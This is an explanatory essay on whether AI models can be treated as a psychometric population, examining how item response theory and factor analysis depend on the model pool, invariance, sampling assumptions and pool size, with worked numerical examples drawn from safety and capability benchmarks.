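# Whether AI models form a psychometric population with stable latent traits

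## What do latent-trait models assume about the things they test?

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as ability, knowledge or personality. Psychometricians ask many people many questions and infer the attribute from the pattern of answers. They call the attribute a latent trait, each question an item, and whoever takes the test an examinee. The field's statistical methods go back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence. Item response theory (IRT), a family of models now widely used in educational testing, took shape in the 1960s in the work of Georg Rasch and of Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews the method and its uses, from the PISA comparisons of school systems to patients' reports of their own health.

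Over the past decade, researchers have begun to apply latent-trait models to AI systems. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts that test, for instance, whether a system refuses a dangerous request. Different AI models take different tests, and a raw pass rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Trait estimates are meant to put them all on one scale, but evaluators who use them have to accept several assumptions about the examinees. Psychometricians made those assumptions with human populations in mind, and researchers dispute whether AI models form a population in that sense.

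### The response matrix

All the methods start from a response matrix, a table with one row per examinee and one column per item. Each cell holds a result, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, lists the dimensions of dozens of these matrices. The one for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, has 134 rows, and the one for CyBench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, has 8.

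In tests where a system acts over many steps, each row stands for an AI model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it search, use tools and recover from errors. Any trait an evaluator estimates from such a row belongs partly to the scaffold, so "examinee" has to mean one AI model in one stated configuration.

Researchers also choose what counts as a pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score a refusal as 1 on most of their harmful-request benchmarks, but they score an answer as 1 on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. The resulting trait may be closer to a disposition than an ability, but the mathematics is the same.

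Many cells are empty because nobody has run every AI model on every benchmark, as Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*. The gaps are seldom random. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, has 72 rows and 1,055 columns but is only 88.8% full because its maintainers tested the older AI models on earlier, shorter problem sets.

### The two-parameter model

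The workhorse of IRT is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the examinee's trait level, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, the examinee has a 50% chance of passing, and a sets how steeply that chance rises with θ around that point.

If an item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5, an examinee at θ = 1 passes with probability σ(1.5 × (1 − 0.5)) = σ(0.75), or about 68%. An examinee at θ = 0 passes with probability σ(−0.75), or about 32%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the same two examinees would pass about 56% and 44% of the time, so the item would hardly separate them.

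Rasch's own, simpler model gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of guessing correctly, which might be about 25% on a four-option question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the equal-discrimination model fitted worse on all eight benchmarks, because fitted discriminations differed roughly tenfold within each one. The guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark by one of their two criteria.

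The equation also shows the problem with raw pass rates. An examinee at θ = 0 passes about 82% of items with a = 1.5 and b = −1, but about 18% of items with the same discrimination and b = 1, even though nothing about the examinee has changed. An evaluator who knew the items' parameters could recover θ = 0 from either set of answers, give or take sampling error. Chen and colleagues note that total scores work well when everyone answers the same items and much less well when they do not.

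In the standard account, the trait fixes the probability of a response but leaves the response itself to chance, as a National Academies Press book on student assessment explains. An AI model that passes an item "68% of the time" therefore has a 68% chance of passing on each attempt. Nobody can check this probability directly with people, because a person who meets the same question fifty times will remember it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, points out that AI evaluators can check it by giving a system the same item repeatedly, with its sampling temperature (the setting that makes outputs vary) above zero, and counting the passes.

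Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item at temperature zero, where a system's output varies little. If an AI model's answer hardly varies, a 68% probability of passing is hard to interpret as that model's own propensity. It is more naturally interpreted as the share of AI models at that trait level that pass, in which case its meaning depends partly on the set of models being tested.

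Psychometricians have two ways of treating the θs, and the choice bears on whether anyone needs a population at all. Rasch treated each examinee's θ as an unknown number to estimate, with no claim about where the examinees came from. The more common approach treats the θs as independent draws from a population with some distribution f. The probability of the whole response matrix is then

L = ∏ᵢ ∫ [ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^(yᵢⱼ) (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − yᵢⱼ) ] f(θ) dθ

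where yᵢⱼ is examinee i's result on item j. In words: take the chance of one examinee's entire row at a given trait level, average that chance over the population, and multiply the results across examinees. Calibration, the estimation of the items' difficulties and discriminations, means searching for the values that make L as large as possible.

Chen and colleagues adopt this second approach and say it may be the firmer basis for statistical inference. They also say the two approaches are nearly equivalent when there are many examinees and many items. So someone who denies that AI models are a sample of anything could use Rasch's treatment. This removes f, but the examinees still influence the results in several other ways.

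### The factor model

Factor analysis is the older relative of IRT. Its equation is

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of an examinee's scores on several tests (measured from the average), f holds the examinee's position on one or more factors, and e is whatever is left over for each test. L, which has nothing to do with the likelihood above, is now a table of loadings: how much each score rises, on average, per unit of each factor. In the one-factor case, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write out for a personality test, an item's loading is its covariance with the factor divided by the factor's variance.

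The formal difference is that a linear factor model describes continuous scores, such as percentages, while IRT describes passes and fails. Chen and colleagues show that the two are closely related. If each item has a hidden continuous score that follows the factor model, and the response matrix records only whether that score reached zero, the result is an IRT model with a slightly different S-shaped curve in place of σ.

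Researchers tend to use factor analysis to find out how many traits underlie a set of tests, and IRT to place examinees and items on a scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used IRT first, fitting a separate 2PL model to each of eight benchmarks, which gave every AI model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations among those estimates, across the 134 AI models with complete data.

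### Where the examinees enter

The model pool is the set of AI models whose answers are used to fit a latent-trait model. It affects the scale's zero and unit, the item parameters, the correlations used to derive the factors, and the reported uncertainty.

The 2PL does not fix the zero point or the unit of the trait scale. Adding 5 to every θ and b leaves each pass probability unchanged, as does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. Analysts therefore set the scale by convention, usually by giving the trait a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population that the pool represents. A reported trait level is thus a position relative to the pool.

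Suppose an evaluator calibrates a test on one pool of AI models and then adds weaker ones. On the old scale, the enlarged pool has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. When the evaluator recalibrates the test, the convention sets the mean back to 0 and the standard deviation back to 1, so every old value θ becomes (θ + 1) / 1.5.

| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI model A, trait level | 1.0 | 1.33 |
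| AI model B, trait level | 0 | 0.67 |
| Item difficulty b | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Item discrimination a | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| A's chance of passing the item | 68% | 68% |

A's answers and its chance of passing each item stayed the same, yet its reported level rose from 1.0 to 1.33. If the trait were skill at cyberattack, a reader who compared the two reports would wrongly conclude that A had become more dangerous. The gap between A and B also shrank, from 1 to 0.67. Ratios changed too. An AI model at 1.0 on the old scale had twice the level of one at 0.5, but on the new scale it has 1.33 times that model's level.

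Stanford AIMS Lab compares such scales to degrees Celsius, where 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. The 2PL scale is somewhat less fixed than Celsius, because it can shift when weaker models are added to the group being tested. Evaluators can hold the scale fixed by tying it to shared items or shared examinees, a procedure called linking, which has its own difficulties.

Item parameters depend on the pool of AI models tested, since the pool's answers are the only data about the items. An item that every model fails has no finite difficulty estimate; we know only that it is too hard for this pool. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped unanswered items and those that showed no variation, going from 5,255 items to 5,067. That is sensible for telling present models apart, but it is a drawback for a hazard test, because a task that no model can do yet may be the one an evaluator most wants on the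 scale when the next system arrives. Even where answers vary, small pools can make the estimates unstable.

Factors depend on the pool even more directly, because they are inferred from correlations between tests, and a correlation requires examinees who differ. It can't be calculated from one AI model or from a hundred identical ones. Suppose two tests each follow x = 0.8f + e, where f is the shared factor and e is leftover variation with variance 0.36. In a pool where the factor has variance 1, the tests correlate at 0.64. If the pool is restricted to AI models of similar standing, so that the factor's standard deviation halves and its variance falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31. The tests and their loadings are unchanged, but a researcher who saw only the second pool could easily conclude that the two tests had little in common.

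The pool also sets the stated uncertainty. Standard errors on item parameters shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examinees, so a larger pool produces tighter intervals. The pool's distribution then works on each examinee's own score, because analysts commonly combine the answers with a prior expectation that the examinee sits somewhere in the standard bell curve. (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do this.)

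If an AI model passes four of six items like the one above, with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, its answers alone give an ability estimate of about 0.96, with a standard error near 0.58. Adding the prior changes the estimate to about 0.73 and the standard error to about 0.48. The extra precision comes from the assumption that the model resembles the rest of the pool. With 25 such items and 17 passes, the prior moves the estimate only from 1.00 to 0.93. Estimates from short tests therefore depend most on this assumption, and short tests are one of the main things that IRT offers to evaluators who want to save money.

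### Two independence assumptions

The likelihood above multiplies probabilities across items and then across examinees. The two multiplications require different assumptions, and either assumption can fail while the other holds.

Local independence requires that, once an examinee's trait level is known, its result on one item gives no further information about its result on another. If an examinee has a 68% chance of passing each of two items, it should pass both about 46% of the time (0.68 × 0.68). If the second item is a light rewording of the first, it will pass both closer to 68% of the time, and an evaluator who still multiplies the probabilities counts the same evidence twice. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, violations in AI testing usually come from asking several questions about one passage or building many prompts on one template. Analysts can check whether pairs of items still correlate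 after the model has accounted for the trait.

Independence of examinees means that each examinee's row of answers is independent of every other examinee's row. Chen and colleagues state this as a separate assumption at the start of their model. A pupil who copies from a neighbour in a school exam violates it. Local independence may still hold for each pupil, but the two pupils' rows together contain little more information than one.

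The damage is easy to see in the extreme case where an analyst copies every row of a response matrix, so that 100 examinees become 200. If the analyst uses no priors on the difficulties and discriminations, their fitted values stay the same, but their standard errors fall by about 29% even though the copies add no information.

Among AI models, rows could be dependent in two ways. Related models might have similar trait levels, which makes the pool a clustered sample, like a survey that interviews whole households. Or they might give the same right and wrong answers to particular items even after controlling for trait level, which is closer to copying. Rasch's treatment of the θs as fixed numbers can accommodate clustering because it requires no assumption about how the examinees were sampled, but it doesn't account for the second kind of dependence. How much of each kind results from AI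 models' shared ancestry is an empirical question.

### Invariance

A common scale also requires that the items work in the same way for everyone on it. William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993, and Sühr and colleagues restate it. Let X be the answers, ξ the trait and g a group of examinees. The test is measurement invariant with respect to g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every trait level y

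where F is the distribution of the answers. Once the trait level is known, in other words, knowing the examinee's group should not help anyone predict its answers. Groups may still differ in their average trait level, even by a great deal. Psychometricians also work with weaker versions, such as metric invariance, which asks only that the factor loadings match across groups.

When invariance fails on a single item, psychometricians speak of differential item functioning, or DIF: examinees with the same trait level pass the item at different rates because of the group they belong to. Chen and colleagues give the case of a reading question on a subject that boys or girls happen to know better. In the 2PL, DIF can take the form of a bonus γ that one group gets inside the brackets:

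P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b) + γ)

If one developer's AI models saw many questions like the earlier item (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) in training, their log-odds of passing it might rise by γ = 0.75. At θ = 0, they would then pass it 50% of the time, compared with 32% for other models at the same θ.

Truong and colleagues expect differential item functioning (DIF) to be worse among AI models than among people, because AI models differ in architecture, training data and optimisation, any of which might make an item easier for one model family than for another of equal ability. Sühr and colleagues reach a similar view from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark with 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. Fine-tuning an AI model on law can raise its average score considerably, and it would be odd to call the gain general intelligence. These are reasons to expect DIF and to test for it, not measurements of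 how much there is.

If invariance holds, the pool has to meet much less demanding requirements, at least for calibration. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) show this in *Psychometric Alignment*. They simulated answers to 50 items from two groups of 200 examinees, estimated the item difficulties separately in each group, and correlated the two sets of estimates. The correlation was about 0.95 both when the groups had the same distribution of ability and when one group was weaker and less varied. It fell to 0.81 when the researchers made 10 of the items function differently between the groups, and to 0.37 when they did this to all 50.

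A pool distorts the relative difficulties of items when its members differ in which items are harder for them, but a skewed pool alone does not. But the simulation assumed that the Rasch model was true, and Truong and colleagues stress that stable relative difficulties are an aspiration, which holds only when the statistical model is correctly specified.

An analyst can't detect some failures of invariance from the answers. To detect DIF, the analyst has to match examinees on the trait, and the only evidence about the trait is their answers to the other items. If a few items are unexpectedly easy for one family of AI models, those items stand out against the rest. But if the difficulty of every item is 0.5 lower for that family, its equation is identical to that of a family whose trait level is 0.5 higher, and no number of answers to those items can distinguish the two. If a developer's AI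 models had trained on the whole test, they would therefore appear more capable on the scale.

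## Is there a population of AI models to sample from?

Test calibration usually treats examinees' trait levels as draws from a population with some distribution f. For a school exam, f might describe the trait levels of all fifteen-year-olds in a country. For AI models, it is much harder to say what f describes, and several researchers doubt that it describes anything.

### Doubts about the population

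Sühr and colleagues mainly criticise giving AI systems tests designed for people, but some of the problems they list would also affect a test designed for AI systems from the start. Psychometricians define a target population and then calibrate the test on a sample from it. The designers of one well-known personality inventory, for example, targeted adults living in English-speaking countries. Sühr and colleagues ask what the equivalent population would be for language models, and which models would represent it. When they wrote, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face, listed about 4,500 models, but many were modified versions of a few base models. Others were specialised models, such as those for writing code, and might form separate classes. Researchers have no common practice for choosing models, so some pick a few that seem reasonable while others analyse thousands.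 Sühr and colleagues add that models may change too quickly for anyone to define a population, in which case AI evaluation would need methods that stay valid without one.

It is also unclear what counts as one member of the population. Benchmarks usually treat each AI model as one examinee. Some researchers instead treat one model as a population and compare the spread of its answers with the spread in a human survey. Others write system prompts (standing instructions that precede a user's message) to create many "personas" from one model. A single trained model could therefore fill one row of the response matrix or a thousand.

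Evaluators can identify the examinee in a test by stating one configuration. This has to include the tools, the system prompt, which can make a model refuse more often, and the reasoning budget, which is the amount of text a model may generate while working towards an answer. But the number of examinees depends on how many configurations the evaluator chooses to test. For example, fifty AI models tested with every combination of four system prompts, three sets of tools and three reasoning budgets make 1,800 examinees.

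Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses latent-factor models but gives three reasons to doubt that language models form a population. One is survivorship, because commercial developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests. This could change the correlations between abilities as well as raise the average. Suppose half of all trained models do well on test A and half on test B, independently, and developers release only those that do well on at least one. Half of the released models that do well on A also do well on B, but all of those that do badly on A do well on B. A researcher who saw only the released models would find a trade-off between two abilities that are unrelated among all trained models.

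Kearns's other reasons are turnover and scale. Human IQ scores drift slowly, whereas the set of current language models changes fast enough to make stable factors hard to find. A language model's size, a published design parameter with no human equivalent, also strongly predicts its scores on most tests, so a supposed ability factor may be a stand-in for size. Unlike the other two problems, the influence of scale would remain even if a researcher had a perfect random sample from a stable population.

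Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, recommends psychometric methods for AI but says it is hard to obtain a sample of language models, let alone define the population. Factor analysis also assumes that loadings are the same for every member of the population, and Federiakin thinks this may not hold across the many architectures called "language models".

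If analysts know the relevant groups, they can check each item for differential item functioning. If they don't, Federiakin suggests mixture models, which assume that the examinees belong to hidden classes, each with its own item parameters. The chance of an examinee's row of answers is then

P(row) = Σₖ πₖ Pₖ(row)

where πₖ is the share of class k in the population and Pₖ(row) is the chance of that row within the class, averaged over trait levels. A mixture model might separate code specialists from general-purpose models, for instance. It does not remove the original difficulty, though, because πₖ is itself a share of some population. If there is no population, πₖ is only a share of the model pool that the analyst happened to use.

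### What defenders of psychometrics can reply

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, made an early case for measuring latent traits in AI systems. They also warned against simply reusing human tests, partly because a trivial change such as reversing the order of the questions can substantially change a language model's answers. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, are more optimistic about carrying the methods over. They treat evaluation as the estimation of one unknown number, the examinee's true ability θ₀. After n similar items, the estimate is roughly normal, with mean θ₀ and variance

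1 / (n I(θ₀)), where I(θ) = a² P(θ)(1 − P(θ))

The standard error of an ability estimate θ is about 1/√(nI), where n is the number of items and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about θ. An item with discrimination a = 1.5 has information 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 for an examinee with an even chance of passing, so 25 such items give a standard error of about 0.27. The formula has no term for other AI models, so once evaluators know the item parameters, they can place a single model on the scale without assuming that it came from any population.

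Zhuang and colleagues have to estimate item parameters from other AI models' answers. They acknowledge that item characteristics often depend on the group of test-takers. For example, language models can get a comparison of 9.12 and 9.9 wrong, though it looks simple to people. Zhuang and colleagues still argue that parameters can carry over from one AI model to another, because AI systems obey "universal laws". They draw a parallel with people, who perform in similar ways because they share a brain structure and ways of learning. Language models mostly share the Transformer architecture, training by next-word prediction and perhaps much of their training data. On this view, the shared origins that worry Sühr and colleagues are an advantage because they make the models comparable.

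As evidence, Zhuang and colleagues cite work by Ye and others, who used records of past experiments to predict language models' scores on new combinations of model family, size and task. The predictions accounted for over 95% of the variance. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that one could predict how a new GPT model with 1,600 billion parameters would do on an unfamiliar task. This goes well beyond the evidence, because regularities among existing combinations may not hold for a much larger model on a new kind of task. They also don't establish invariance across model families. Zhuang and colleagues allow that AI may eventually need its own "Machine Psychometrics".

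Psychologists rarely have a proper random sample either, and many of their studies use students or paid online volunteers. Defenders could fairly say this to anyone who demands perfect sampling. But even a poor sample of people comes from a definite population. If a study of adults contains too many students, a psychologist can look up the share of students among adults and reweight the data. An evaluator with too many variants of one base model can't make the same correction, because there is no known figure for the share those variants should have.

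Rasch had a more principled answer, which he called specific objectivity. If his model fits, a comparison between two examinees does not depend on which items they took, and a comparison between two items does not depend on who took them. Consider AI models A and B, and any item that exactly one of them passes. Under the Rasch model (with every discrimination set to 1),

P(A passed | only one of A and B passed) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

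The item's difficulty cancels out. If A passes 60 items that B fails, and B passes 20 that A fails, the estimated gap between them is ln(60/20), or about 1.1. This estimate uses no data from any other AI model. The same algebra works for items. Among examinees that pass exactly one of two items, the proportion that passed item 1 is σ(b₂ − b₁), whatever their trait levels.

This would largely answer the sampling objection if the Rasch model fitted, but the cancellation works only when all items have the same discrimination. Suppose item 1 has a = 0.5 and b = 0, while item 2 has a = 1.5 and b = 1. For an examinee that passes just one of them, the log-odds that it was item 1 are

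0.5θ − 1.5(θ − 1) = 1.5 − θ

At θ = 0 the chance is 82%, and at θ = 3 it is 18%, so item 1 looks easier in a pool of weak models and harder in a pool of strong ones. The tenfold differences in discrimination that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found therefore rule out specific objectivity, in Rasch's strict sense, for their safety benchmarks. If the 2PL is correct, its item parameters should still be the same in every pool, up to the choice of zero and unit. But analysts can no longer cancel out the trait levels, so they have to estimate them or assume a distribution for them. Under both the Rasch model and the 2PL, analysts also have to assume that the items work the same way for the next AI model as for the earlier ones, because algebra can't establish this invariance.

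Someone could instead deny that evaluators are sampling at all. Developers release a finite number of models, so an evaluator could list them and test every one. For frontier models, the most capable at a given time, the list would be short. This census reply has real force, because ordinary standard errors assume that the examinees are a small part of something larger. When a researcher tests n members of a finite population of N, the standard error of a simple average has to be multiplied by

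√((N − n) / (N − 1))

which is zero when n = N. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard comes close to this case. It stopped taking submissions in March 2025 with 4,576 models on it, and Kearns had complete results for 4,395. If those 4,576 models are the population, and the missing ones are missing at random, the usual standard error of an average score is about five times too large.

But a census requires a rule for what to list and what to count as one model. The leaderboard covered only open models, those whose weights anyone can download. Results were permanent once a model was submitted, which discourages selective reporting, but developers still chose what to submit. Kearns also describes a study by Ilić and Gignac, who started with 3,862 models from the leaderboard's earlier version and kept 591 after removing those they considered redundant.

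Such choices can reverse a conclusion even when every model is measured, because trait levels are relative to the pool. For example, a list might contain 90 variants of one base model, all at trait level −1, and 10 unrelated models, all at +1. If every entry counts once, the mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so a new model at 0 is 1.33 standard deviations above average. If the 90 variants count as one model, the mean is about 0.82 and the standard deviation about 0.57, so the same new model is 1.42 standard deviations below average.

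### Description, prediction and properties inside a model

How well these replies work depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A fitted latent-trait model might support a description of the AI models tested, a prediction about the next AI model, or a claim about a property inside one of the AI models. These claims need different evidence and are easy to confuse.

The census reply is enough if an evaluator only wants to describe a listed set of models. The evaluator can accurately report that one factor accounts for most of the variation among them, whether or not they represent anything else. Federiakin leans towards this reading, saying that researchers should treat latent variables as convenient, compact representations of the data rather than as causes in the strict sense. Selective release does not make such a description false. In the example of tests A and B, the trade-off exists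 among the released models. A reader would be wrong only to assume that it also exists among the unreleased ones, or that it explains how the models work.

A complete list of current AI models is not enough to support predictions about future ones. A statistician can treat the listed models as the output of a process that will also produce the next model, but this again assumes a population, now consisting of the models the process could produce. The predictions also require the process to stay sufficiently similar, which a list of its past output cannot guarantee.

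However, an evaluator can score a new model on items calibrated with older models even if the older models are not a random sample, as long as the items work the same way for the new model. Short tests rely on items working in the same way, and they can work well. Zhuang and colleagues report that researchers chose 50 items from a benchmark of nearly 1,000 and obtained a rank correlation of 90% with the full results. Such findings show that answers to some items are good predictors of answers to others, but they are weaker evidence about a new model that differs from all those used to choose the items.

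Forecasting a model's trait level before anyone has tested it also requires a stable trend, but not a random sample. Kearns describes a method by Ruan and others, who worked with 77 language models, fitted their equations only to the weaker ones and extrapolated to the stronger ones. Their forecasts were more accurate than those based on computing power or model size alone. A pool that deliberately leaves out the best models is far from random, so this is good evidence that prediction depends on regularity rather than on representative sampling, though not that the regularity will last.

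Evaluators can also assume a population without noticing, by combining a model's answers with the usual bell-curve prior centred on the pool's average. If a model passes all six items of a test, each with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5, its estimated trait level is about 1.55, however far its true level lies beyond the test's range. This prior is a poor assumption for a model built to surpass the old pool. If the trait is a dangerous capability, evaluators would underestimate the danger.

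Even an ideal population of AI models would not establish that a property exists inside any one model, because factor analysis explains differences between examinees. Suppose that models that refuse to help with malware also tend to refuse to help with weapons, because developers who train for one usually train for the other. A factor analysis would find a common "refusal" factor, and the correlation behind it would be real. Yet within any one of these models, the two behaviours might rest on separate mechanisms, and further training might remove one and leave the other intact. It would also be a mistake to infer from the lack of a factor that models lack an ability, since identical copies of a capable model would yield no factor.

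Wang and colleagues move rather quickly between these claims. They cite a factor analysis of 29 language models that found three factors, and describe such traits as constructs "inherent in AI systems". They also say that evaluators could use a system's communication and reasoning skills to predict confidently how it would perform as a general medical assistant, without testing it on the specific tasks. The factor analysis describes how 29 models differed. It gives some reason to look for similar differences among later models, but little reason to think that each model contains three corresponding abilities.

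To find out what is inside one model, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. Kearns says his fitted model is purely observational and supports no claims about causes, and he suggests intervening on the internal circuits that researchers have linked to a capability. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers have an unusual advantage because they can give a model the same question with the answer options reordered, hold its training data fixed, or fine-tune it further on the test task, and see which scores change. None of these experiments requires a population of models, but an experiment on one model does not show that the result holds for another.

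## How many models are enough to estimate a trait?

AI evaluators usually have far more questions than models, whereas exam boards usually have more pupils than questions. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a response matrix for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, that covers 48 models and 12,257 questions. A 2PL has two parameters per question, so fitting one to this matrix means estimating 24,514 item parameters, with at most 48 answers for each pair. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a study of exam data simulated by ChatGPT, repeats the usual advice for human tests, which is to have more than 500 examinees and more than 20 items.

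Thousands of items can't make up for missing examinees. Each new item adds evidence about the AI models' trait levels, but it also brings a difficulty and a discrimination of its own, and the main evidence about those is its own column of answers. The same matrix can therefore serve one purpose very well and another badly. If all 12,257 items had discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5, and the evaluator knew this, the standard error of a trait level near 0 would be about 0.01. The errors on the item's own parameters are much larger, even for an evaluator who somehow knows every trait level exactly and whose model pool follows the standard bell curve:

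| AI models in the pool | Standard error of a (true value 1.5) | Standard error of b (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 81 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 192 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

With 48 models, a 95% interval for the item's discrimination runs from about 0.55 to 2.45, so the evaluator can hardly tell whether the item discriminates weakly or very strongly. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations with up to 1,000 models.

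The number of models near the item's difficulty matters even more than the total. Suppose the item is much harder, with b = 3. Only about three models in a pool of 100 would pass it, and the standard error of its difficulty would be about 1.0, compared with 0.17 for the item at b = 0.5. An evaluator would need more than 3,000 models from the same bell curve to measure the hard item as precisely as the moderate one. (These are large-sample formulas, which are themselves shaky when three models pass.)

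A large pool of models also doesn't help if their results on an item are unrelated to the trait. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a 2PL to more than 6,500 model entries on MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro, and still estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items. An item with zero discrimination has no meaningful difficulty, because its curve is flat.

### Items with no finite estimate

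In a small pool, an item's discrimination may have no finite estimate at all. Consider six AI models with trait levels of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The three weakest fail an item and the three strongest pass it. If the item's difficulty is 0, the likelihood of those six answers is

[σ(0.5a) σ(1.5a) σ(2.5a)]²

Each term appears twice because a model at 1.5, say, passes with the same probability as a model at −1.5 fails. All three terms grow with a:

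| Discrimination a | Likelihood of the six answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.999 |

The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the discrimination increases but never reaches it, so no finite discrimination is the best estimate. Software will usually report a large number anyway, but that number depends on where the search stopped. The difficulty is uncertain too, because when the curve is almost a vertical step, the step could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

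If the model at −0.5 had passed and the model at 0.5 had failed, the best estimate of a would have been about 1.2 instead of infinite. Clean splits are common in a pool this small. With a true discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, 36% of the time an item would split these six models so that the three weakest fail and the three strongest pass. About 74% of the time, there would be no finite estimate of a, counting the cases where all six models pass or all six fail.

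Clean splits are rarer in larger pools, but an item that only the strongest model passes will cleanly split a pool of any size. Among thousands of items, some will be passed only by the strongest model by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the resulting discrimination estimates distort item selection, since an evaluator who wants the most discriminating items will choose those with runaway estimates first.

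### Simulations and split pools

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, used simulation to study the problem more generally. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models, and checked how well different estimation tools recovered the true values. Across 18,000 conditions, they examined model rankings, predicted performance, item characteristics, and whether each tool could finish the computation.

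Jiang and colleagues compared four estimation tools. Marginal maximum likelihood, the usual calibration method, averages over an assumed population. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, which is slow. Variational inference replaces that process with a faster approximation, and the pseudo-Siamese estimator uses neural networks. They found that classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

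Evaluators face a difficult choice because AI data often have all of these features at once. Jiang and colleagues note that abilities in AI benchmarks may be skewed, clustered or have several peaks. If an analyst assumes a single bell curve for a pool with two separate clusters, the item parameters may be distorted, because the fitting procedure has to reconcile the answers with the wrong distribution.

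Some researchers report stable estimates from very small pools. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates item difficulties from 12 models, then removes each model in turn and refits on the other 11. The refitted difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark checked. But the overlap between the two pools could produce most of that agreement by itself. If every item were equally hard and its pass rate varied only by chance, the pass rates of 12 models would still correlate at about 0.96 with those of 11 of the same models. The check is good evidence that no single model dominates the estimates, but weak evidence that 12 other models would give similar ones.

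Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a stricter check, using pools with no model in common. They randomly split their AI models into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. Over ten random splits, these items kept an average of only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests.

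Some loss is inevitable when an evaluator selects the items with the highest discrimination estimates. Suppose all 520 items on a test have a true discrimination of 1.5 and are calibrated on 96 models. The standard error is then about 0.34, so the top 25 items will average about 2.2 by luck. In a second pool they will fall back to 1.5, or 68% of the first average. AdvBench, which also has 520 items, lost far more, as one would expect if runaway estimates were common among its top 25. The full pool should give more precise estimates than either half because it has twice as many models. But related models may have ended up in different halves, which could make the two fits agree more than fits to unrelated models would.

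Model rankings tend to be more robust than item parameters. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 2PL trait estimates ranked models in nearly the same order as their ordinary safety scores, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. This is reassuring for an evaluator who only wants a ranking, but it also means the trait estimates added little to the ordinary scores for that purpose. Spagliardi and colleagues say the trait estimates still separated models when several scored above 0.95. Those finer distinctions are probably the least reliable, because they depend on few failures and on the estimated weights of particular items.

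When models answer the same items, the 2PL ranks them by the sum of the discriminations of the items they pass. Suppose model A passes items with estimated discriminations of 2.0 and 0.8, while model B passes two others at 1.2 each. A ranks higher, with 2.8 to B's 2.4. If the true discrimination of A's first item is 1.3, A's total is 2.1 and B should rank higher. An error of 0.7 is not unusual when discriminations are estimated from 48 models. Such errors largely cancel out over hundreds of items, but they may not over ten.

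Recovering a ranking is therefore only weak evidence that the item parameters are right. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) studies the neural estimator using data on 12 models and tests whether small subsets of items recover the ranking from the full test. Even randomly chosen subsets produced rankings that correlated with the full ranking at roughly 0.86 to 0.99. According to the paper, this task is comparatively easy because the full and subset rankings come from the same fitted parameters.

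### Priors and simpler models

The most common remedy is a prior, which assigns low probability to extreme parameter values before the analyst looks at the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept, −ab. With these priors, the top items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench in the split-half check, while most estimates stayed the same. They recommend such priors as standard practice for pools of this size.

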